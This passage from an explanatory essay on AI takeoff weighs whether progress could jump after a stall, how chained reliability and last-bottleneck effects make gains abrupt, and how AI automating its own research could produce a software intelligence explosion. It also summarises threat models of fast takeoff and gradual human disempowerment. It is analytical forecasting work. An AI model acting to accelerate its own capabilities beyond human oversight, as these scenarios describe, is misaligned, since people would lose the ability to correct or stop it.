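The next table gives the size of the resulting jump in years of earlier progress, the measure that AI Impacts uses. The calculation assumes that effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year before the stall, that extra computation during the stall was almost useless to the old method, and that the new algorithm can use all of that extra computation at once.

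| Gain from the new algorithm alone | No extra computation | Fivefold rise | 198-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as efficient | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |

The overhang adds a little over two years of progress to any discovery if investment keeps growing, and about eight months if spending stays flat. After four years of growing investment, the new algorithm would have to be 81 times as efficient as the old one to bring AI back to its earlier trend, or about 3,200 times if spending had been flat. Even a jump that only made up for lost time could be dangerous, because several years of progress might arrive in one training run.

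The table may understate the jump if the new algorithm works better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements in LLM training helped more when developers used more computation. The transformer was one of them, but developers had to spend years building bigger computers to get its full benefit, so the gains came gradually. After a stall, developers would already have the computers, and a method that looked only slightly better in a small test might be far better in its first large run.

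Other complications make the jump smaller. Chip designers have tailored current hardware to LLMs, and a very different algorithm might run poorly on it. Developers would also need time to make the new method work across thousands of chips.

More computation may not raise ability quickly either. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero, another of DeepMind's Go programs, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human might take 30 to 300 times as much computation. A 200-fold overhang could cover most or all of that. But in practice he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AI matches the best people. He puts the whole distance at about 5.5 standard deviations, which would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation at that rate. A 200-fold overhang would then cover about half the distance.

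The overhang matters less to Byrnes's own scenario. If human-level training takes 2 × 10²² operations, the computation used in a single 10²⁶-operation training run could already train 5,000 such systems without a stall. Four more years of growing investment would raise this number to about a million, but the algorithm would still be the decisive change.

The 200-fold case is also hard to reconcile with a real stall. A company spending $10 billion a year on computing would have to raise that to $390 billion while its models hardly improved, and investors would probably refuse to pay. Spending might even fall, as it did in past AI winters. If it halved every year, then after four years a year's spending would buy only about a third as much computation as at the start, despite better hardware. Existing chips would remain, but they would be ageing.

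Spending need not collapse, however. Models that have stopped improving can still be profitable, and companies might spend years putting them to use. The companies would need data centres to run the models, and could later use some of these for a new algorithm. The rise seems likely to be closer to fivefold than 200-fold, because spending would keep growing at the old rate through a long stall only if investors were very patient.

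Less money could also delay the discovery, though it might instead speed it up. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that excitement about LLMs drew effort away from other approaches and set AI back by five to ten years. If so, a stall would free researchers to work on alternatives, some of which would need little computation to test.

### Whether current methods lack something basic

Other researchers share Byrnes's view that something is missing. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that released models learn essentially nothing, because people do the learning for them. Engineers choose the data, design the rewards and decide the order of training, whereas a child decides what to attend to, when to watch and when to try something.

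They propose combining two kinds of learning that AI researchers have mostly developed separately. Learning from observation, as in pretraining, scales well, but the model can't choose what data it needs next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. Learning from action can find new solutions but needs many attempts and a well-defined reward. In their design, a controller switches between the two and selects the data for each, much as engineers do now. An outer process modelled on evolution would tune the controller and the starting state of both learning systems.

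This is a plan for research, and it would probably lead to a different kind of jump from the one Byrnes expects. Most of its parts already exist, so developers could add them to current systems one at a time. The outer process might also need a lot of compute. If it had to simulate 10,000 lifetimes of learning, each at Greenblatt's estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations, it would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 30 times as many as a 10²⁶-operation run. A method that needed this much compute would benefit greatly from an overhang, and no one could develop it on a gaming card.

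Dupoux and colleagues also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as suggesting that the current approach may be reaching diminishing returns. They add a concern from Sutton and the DeepMind researcher David Silver that systems which don't interact with the world can't learn anything beyond what people already know. Reinforcement learning has partly addressed this, because models can now try things and get a result from a proof checker or a running program. The concern still applies to tasks that have no quick and reliable check, such as running a company.

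None of this shows that a stall has begun, and the best evidence is against it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. So there was no stall in April 2026, at least in the abilities these measures cover.

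The researchers attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which came from a newer way of training and using LLMs. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes progress in general as a series of S-shaped curves, where each method eventually levels off and the trend continues only if another takes over. Go programs that relied on tree search alone had stalled well below the level of human champions before DeepMind added neural networks. Reasoning models could level off in the same way, and progress would then stall unless developers already had the next method working.

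## How gradual improvements could produce a sudden change

In gradual integration, companies keep improving the systems they already have, without needing a new method. These improvements can produce a sudden jump in results when many steps must all succeed, when one slow task has been holding up the rest of a job, or when a process begins to reinforce itself.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time.

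| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with a chance of success s is:

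length = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, the same is true of a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the model could now finish tasks ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that progress on the error rate seems to level off because the rate can't fall below zero. But if the rate keeps falling by the same proportion each year, the length of the tasks the model can finish grows exponentially.

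This produces a steep rise in success, but not an overnight one. To go from finishing a 100-step task 10% of the time to 90%, an agent has to cut its error rate per step about 22-fold. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had found that the length of tasks that leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a 22-fold cut takes about two and a half years, or about 16 months if the doubling time is halved. Ord calculated that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two more years.

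Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But after 15 turns, the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, was still right less than half the time, partly because models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not.

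Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, could do more than 100. So the number of steps a model can complete has already jumped at least once, but the cause was a new training method rather than the gradual removal of errors.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) reports a similar effect in programming. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Longer tasks can therefore be harder than the formula implies, and an improvement that stops mistakes from spreading could bring a larger gain than a test of single steps would predict.

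Ord's first analysis assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. Ord withdrew that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls during a task. With Hamilton's curve, going from 10% to 90% success would take a 170-fold improvement, or more than four years at the seven-month doubling pace. His curve also implies that the tasks a model completes 99% of the time are a twentieth as long as METR's curve implies.

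But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Repeated runs are more informative. When METR had a model attempt the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Some of that agreement may come from runs that shared the same computers and settings, but it still suggests that a model usually either succeeds consistently at a given task or fails consistently. An employer who needs one particular task could therefore see an agent go from useless to dependable within a release or two, while the average success rate over thousands of tasks rises slowly.

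### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights) could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. Prompting models to write out their reasoning only started to help at around 100 billion.

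One example bears on whether AI needs a paradigm shift. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with broadly the same design at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's failure was due to insufficient scale.

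In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Arithmetic tests gave no credit unless every digit was correct, so a model had to get several steps right in a row. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 59%.

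Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 answers by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They then made image models show "emergent" abilities by choosing equally strict metrics.

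They did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and later work found jumps that remained when the metric changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of questions, scores rose smoothly from the start. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so this was more of a bend in the curve than a jump, but nobody could have predicted it from the flat part of the curve.

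Chance can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. Some learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data and others did not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. A developer who trained only one model of each size would have seen a sudden jump, at a model size that depended partly on luck. Developers of the largest models are in roughly that position, because they can't afford to repeat a full training run many times. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds at that scale.

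Many abrupt changes also happen within a single training run, where users never see them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated a model's overall loss into parts and found sudden improvements in particular skills, such as carrying a digit. The overall curve stayed smooth because the improvements came at different times. For a jump to be visible from outside, many skills would have to improve at the same time, or one skill would have to improve many others.

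In-context learning may be a skill of the second kind. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer suddenly got better at it after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Current models pass that point in the first thousandth of their training, long before release.

A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which reflect real changes inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues' advice is sound for forecasting, since a score that gives partial credit can reveal progress years before a model gets whole answers right. But such a score doesn't make the consequences any more gradual. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*,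 Wei has argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. The same is true of a bank transfer or an attempt to break into a network.

### The last bottleneck

Automating most of a job may save less time than one would expect. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still does the other 10% at the old speed, the whole job is only ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. In general:

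greatest speed-up = 1 / (1 − share automated)

The next table applies this to a job that takes a person 1,000 hours. Its last column assumes, more realistically, that AI does its part 1,000 times as fast as a person.

| Share automated | Hours left for a person | Greatest speed-up | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 91 |
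| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 1,000 |

Automating the first 90% of the job makes it ten times faster, and automating the last 10% makes it another hundred times faster. Extrapolating from the first half would therefore badly underestimate the final speedup. If the job is AI research, the extra speed would also bring the next improvements sooner.

The table shows how speed changes with the share of tasks automated, not with time. The last few tasks to be automated are probably the hardest, so moving from 99% to 100% could take longer than everything before it. Removing one bottleneck may also expose another. A law firm that can write a brief in a minute still has to wait for the court. On the other hand, employers don't have to automate every remaining task. They can drop some, or redesign the work so that nobody needs to do them.

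Checking is often the last task to be automated, and it combines the bottleneck with chained reliability. Suppose it costs $10 to check each piece of an agent's work, and a mistake that gets through costs $200. Checking is worthwhile as long as the agent fails more than 5% of the time. When a new version reduces failures from 6% to 4%, the employer should stop checking. If checking was the 10% of the job that people still did, this two-point improvement removes the tenfold limit.

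Some employers would keep checking AI work for longer than others. A bank that loses $20,000 from each mistake would keep checking until failures fell to 0.05%. Across an economy, these different thresholds would spread the change over years, even if it were sudden for each firm. The change would be more concentrated if many firms followed the same rule, for instance because one insurer or regulator decided when an industry could do without human review.

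### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI to cross more dramatic thresholds. They first compare this to nuclear fission, in If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. A little more uranium is enough to move the pile from the first case to the second, even though the physics is the same in both.

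The comparison is with a single nuclear pile that suddenly goes from inert to extremely reactive. Nuclear bombs were also much more powerful than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that this was a separate jump.

The comparison with a nuclear pile applies only to processes whose output produces more of the same output. Better spreadsheets or translations don't lead to still better ones by themselves. AI research might work that way, if each improvement helps a system find the next. But the speed would depend on how long each round takes. If each neutron in a pile leads to 1.01 new ones, the number of neutrons grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 rounds, which can take well under a second. If a round of AI research took a month, the same ratio would produce growth of only 13% a year. Explosive growth in AI would require a ratio well above one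 or very short rounds.

There is also some warning before a pile becomes critical. Below the threshold, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − ratio) neutrons, the same formula as for the last bottleneck. The total is 10 at a ratio of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they built the first reactor, and used it to predict when the pile would become critical. They could because they understood the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody knows where the thresholds are.

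Their other comparison is with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky also used in his debate with Christiano. They add that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and grew to that size by small steps. Christiano's reply about what evolution was selecting for weakens the comparison considerably, though it doesn't rule out a threshold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises that reply, but its author ends up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

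*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) raises a different objection, that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Humans acquired language and a culture that builds on itself, and chimpanzees have neither. Language models have had both from the start, because they learn from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI. Something else might, such as pooling experience between copies, which people can't do directly.

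Size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold might be. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, leading models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is equivalent to repeating the proportional increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's five or six times. The models became much more useful, but none of those increases made them as different from their predecessors as humans are from other apes.

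A more modest version of the argument fits gradual integration better. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human intelligence may have needed several abilities, each of which had to be good enough before the whole worked. AI might have most of them already and lack one, such as long-term memory. Supplying it could then produce a large jump even if the new part was unremarkable. This is plausible, because it only requires abilities to depend on one another, as the steps of a task do. But it can't tell anyone in advance which part is missing, or whether just one is. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case that superintelligence would be fatal depends on a fast takeoff.)

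### What accumulates

Developers can improve an agent without changing the underlying model much. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power for that training still helps.

Tools remove whole classes of error. For example, an agent can run a calculation instead of estimating the answer. Memory files and longer contexts let the agent work for longer without losing track of what it has done.

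Delegation can have a larger effect. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent starts with a clean context, without the earlier mistakes that made models worse in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The first agent can also ask the second to review its work. If the reviewer catches and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, an agent that is 99% reliable per step becomes 99.9% reliable, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90% with no change to the model. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since two copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes.

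An agent's permissions can change more abruptly than its ability, because a company either gives it access to a payment system or doesn't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system. A company could have required approval for those two and let the agent do the rest alone. If the company later dropped that requirement, the agent's effect on the world would change at once, even if its ability stayed the same.

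Dependence on agents builds up more slowly, is harder to reverse, and wouldn't show up in a test of the model. Once a company has stopped hiring juniors and its remaining staff have forgotten how to do the work, it can't easily switch the agents off, even if they turn out to be worse than it thought.

### Positions that need no breakthrough

The engineer Eric Drexler described a future of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating, designing a circuit or testing software. Some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

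Drexler thought AI progress could be fast, though he rejected the idea that one agent would suddenly rewrite itself into a superintelligence. In his account, automating AI development piece by piece would make it faster and faster. The last-bottleneck calculation implies that most of the speedup would come near the end. Today's agents only partly fit his account. Companies assemble them from models, tools and other agents, but the same general model often performs most of the tasks, and users increasingly give it broad goals.

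Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and deny that there will be an abrupt change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and adoption, which they expect to move only as fast as people and institutions can change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people will spend more of their working time supervising AI.

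Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important jobs to stay well short of the bottom row of the bottleneck table. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts, where somebody has to take responsibility for a decision, but less so for software, where a company can try a new agent in an afternoon and undo most of its mistakes. It is also weaker for harms that don't require institutions to adopt AI, such as cyberattacks by criminals. Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. However, many of those people may use it only lightly, and their employers may not have reorganised anything around it.

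Jan Kulveit and colleagues think slow change could be just as dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that need disappears. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to voters. Each institution that moves away from human interests makes it harder for people to use the others to correct it.

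This argument requires no jump in ability and no AI system that plans to seize power. Each step could be small and even popular. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the loss of influence could become permanent, so there could be a threshold, but people might not notice they had crossed it until they tried to turn back. The paper doesn't show that this outcome is likely. The argument depends on voters failing to act while they still have the power to tax AI companies and share the proceeds.

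## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

AI research could sustain a chain reaction if each improvement in AI added more research capacity than the next improvement needed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out when this would happen, assuming that AI does all the work of improving AI software and that the supply of chips has stopped growing. They call accelerating progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

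### The feedback equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of hardware. A more capable model also raises S, by as much as the gain in efficiency that would have added the same amount of useful work. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. In suitable units, the model assumes that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles each time R doubles. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

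Once AI does all the research, the flow of new effort is proportional to S. A doubling of S in effect doubles the workforce, which then does the same amount of research in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but with twice the workforce it takes only 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes 1.35 times as long.

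The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that a huge automated workforce could cut this to a month or two.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 435 days | 4.4 years |
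| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 hours | 80 days |

The dividing line is 1 because at that value the workforce grows exactly as fast as the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows down. If it takes four, the pace stays the same.

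If the model is taken literally, an r above 1 makes efficiency infinite in a finite time. At r = 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times within 275 days. Real systems must level off because a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of work, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions usually slow this kind of growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches a singularity.

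But if r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings before falling to zero, software would still become about 1,000 times as efficient in six months. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to be only slightly above human level. People vary widely in ability, and developers will probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

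Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. At r = 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined, and the improvement would start from systems that could already do AI research by themselves.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while people still do the research. If growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by about 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates to get an r of 4. They warn that this figure is especially rough.

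The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

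Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. The median estimates of r were all above 1, but the data could not rule out lower values. For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so research seems to yield unusually high returns in software.

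Later estimates use more data on AI itself. They include one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and others in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance. This suits the feedback equation better than the compute needed to train them, because it determines how many automated researchers a data centre can run.

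| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware growing | – | 1–4 |
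| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware fixed | – | 0.5–2 |

Nearly all these ranges include 1, so the estimates don't settle whether an explosion would happen. Eth and Davidson's ranges also rely on judgement. They raised the measured values of r because these leave out improvements made after training and many gains in capability. They thought accounting for either omission might double r. They then lowered the result because hardware would no longer be growing. Each adjustment could move r from one side of 1 to the other.

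A commenter made a similar complaint about Davidson and Houlden's takeoff forecast. Half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI lab employees, and the commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

Estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, whose number has grown about 2.4-fold a year at leading labs. But researchers also use computers, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and computing power each supplied half of research effort, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

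### Computation for experiments

AI researchers need hardware to test their ideas, and in this model that hardware stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

The equation can include this by having research effort grow as S^p instead of S. If AI labour is all that research needs, p is 1. If research also needs something that isn't growing, such as chips, p is lower. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × p is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, so progress slows.

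Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. An algorithm that halves the computation needed to train a small model lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which pushes p back towards 1. This works if small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But if researchers need to test ideas on the largest models their hardware can train, better software will make those models more powerful without letting researchers run more experiments.

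Automated researchers could also save computation by choosing experiments more carefully, finding bugs before starting a run and stopping unpromising runs early. Some of these savings are limited. For example, finding every bug in advance saves only the computation that bugs used to waste.

Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computation in AI research, using changes in the relative prices of the two. The results were inconclusive.

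Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if developers stopped increasing the computation used for training, which would halve r. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the effect may be smaller than past data imply, because developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale as a result of building ever-larger computers. With fixed hardware, they would look for other kinds.

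Training time also limits how fast the loop can run, since it can't repeat every few days if each new generation of AI needs months of training. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. The argument seems right if training runs can keep getting shorter, but developers would have to give up some capability in each generation to shorten them.

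### Data and the paradigm tax

Training data have grown along with computing power, but Forethought argues that an explosion wouldn't require data to grow even faster, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved it by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from software that people wrote. All these methods rely on skills that people already have. AI that is better than any person at research will itself have to produce examples better than any that people can provide, which takes more computation. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving the problem.

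Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, past estimates of r partly reflect a supply of human expertise that AI would eventually use up.

Forethought's "paradigm tax" comes from the way AI would first match human researchers. It would probably generalise worse than people and need more examples to learn something new, but it would make up for this with speed, greater numbers and a vast amount of human writing about current methods. If AI then invented a successor to the transformer, the next model would have no textbooks, tutorials or years of discussion about it to learn from, so AI might be worse than people at working with its own inventions.

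A few AI-written papers wouldn't solve this, because today's models learn a technique from a huge variety of examples of its use. AI could generate millions of such examples, or developers could find better learning methods, but either would take research effort and computation. Companies could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but they would then miss some of the best ones.

Forethought's main reply is that a constant handicap doesn't stop acceleration. Suppose the handicap makes every doubling take 1.5 times as long. At r = 1.2, ten doublings would take 283 days instead of 188, but each would still take 0.89 times as long as the one before. This is correct if the handicap is constant, but if that multiple grew by more than about 12% with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. The handicap could rise for a while as the work moved further from anything people had written about,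 but it would fall once AI could learn new ideas from as few examples as people need.

### What each pathway changes

Continual learning adds a source of data. As S rises, the same chips do more useful work for customers and so generate more experience to learn from. If experience accumulates in proportion to S and raises S with its own exponent, that exponent adds to r. Suppose r is 0.9 and the exponent for experience is an illustrative 0.2. With research alone, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 1.08 times as long as the last. With experience included, the exponents sum to 1.1, and each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last.

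However, experience from real jobs would arrive too slowly to help much if software were doubling every few days. Continual learning may matter more for its effect on the paradigm tax, because a model that learns well from a few examples would need less written material about each new method.

A discovery raises S in one step, but its effect on later progress depends on the kind of discovery. If it is a shortcut to improvements that researchers would eventually have made anyway, it uses up the easier steps. After a hundredfold gain of this kind, equal to about 6.6 doublings, the next doubling would take about seven times as long as it would have without the discovery if r = 0.7, but less than half as long if r = 1.2. If the discovery instead opens up a new set of improvements that are no harder to find than the old ones, a hundredfold gain would make every later doubling 100 times as fast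 at either value of r.

Byrnes expects something like the second kind, because he thinks it would take very little research to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence. A new paradigm could also have its own value of r, in which case we would learn little about it from estimates based on LLMs.

Gradual integration raises the share of research that AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that each advance in software then speeds up a larger part of the research process. In the simplest version, p equals the automated share. At r = 1.2, progress starts to accelerate by itself when AI does more than 83% of the research. At r = 3, the threshold falls to a third, and if r is below 1, even full automation is not enough.

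This version understates the problem if the remaining human tasks hold up all the others. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions. AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck, and it has to become efficient quickly enough to supply more and more labour, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI takes over tasks by combining the growth in METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that pace, the returns for taking over tasks are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an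 explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, leading Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

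The loop may also strengthen for only part of the work. As in the last-bottleneck calculation, any component that AI doesn't improve limits the gain from improving the others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress speeds up until the unimproved component becomes the bottleneck.

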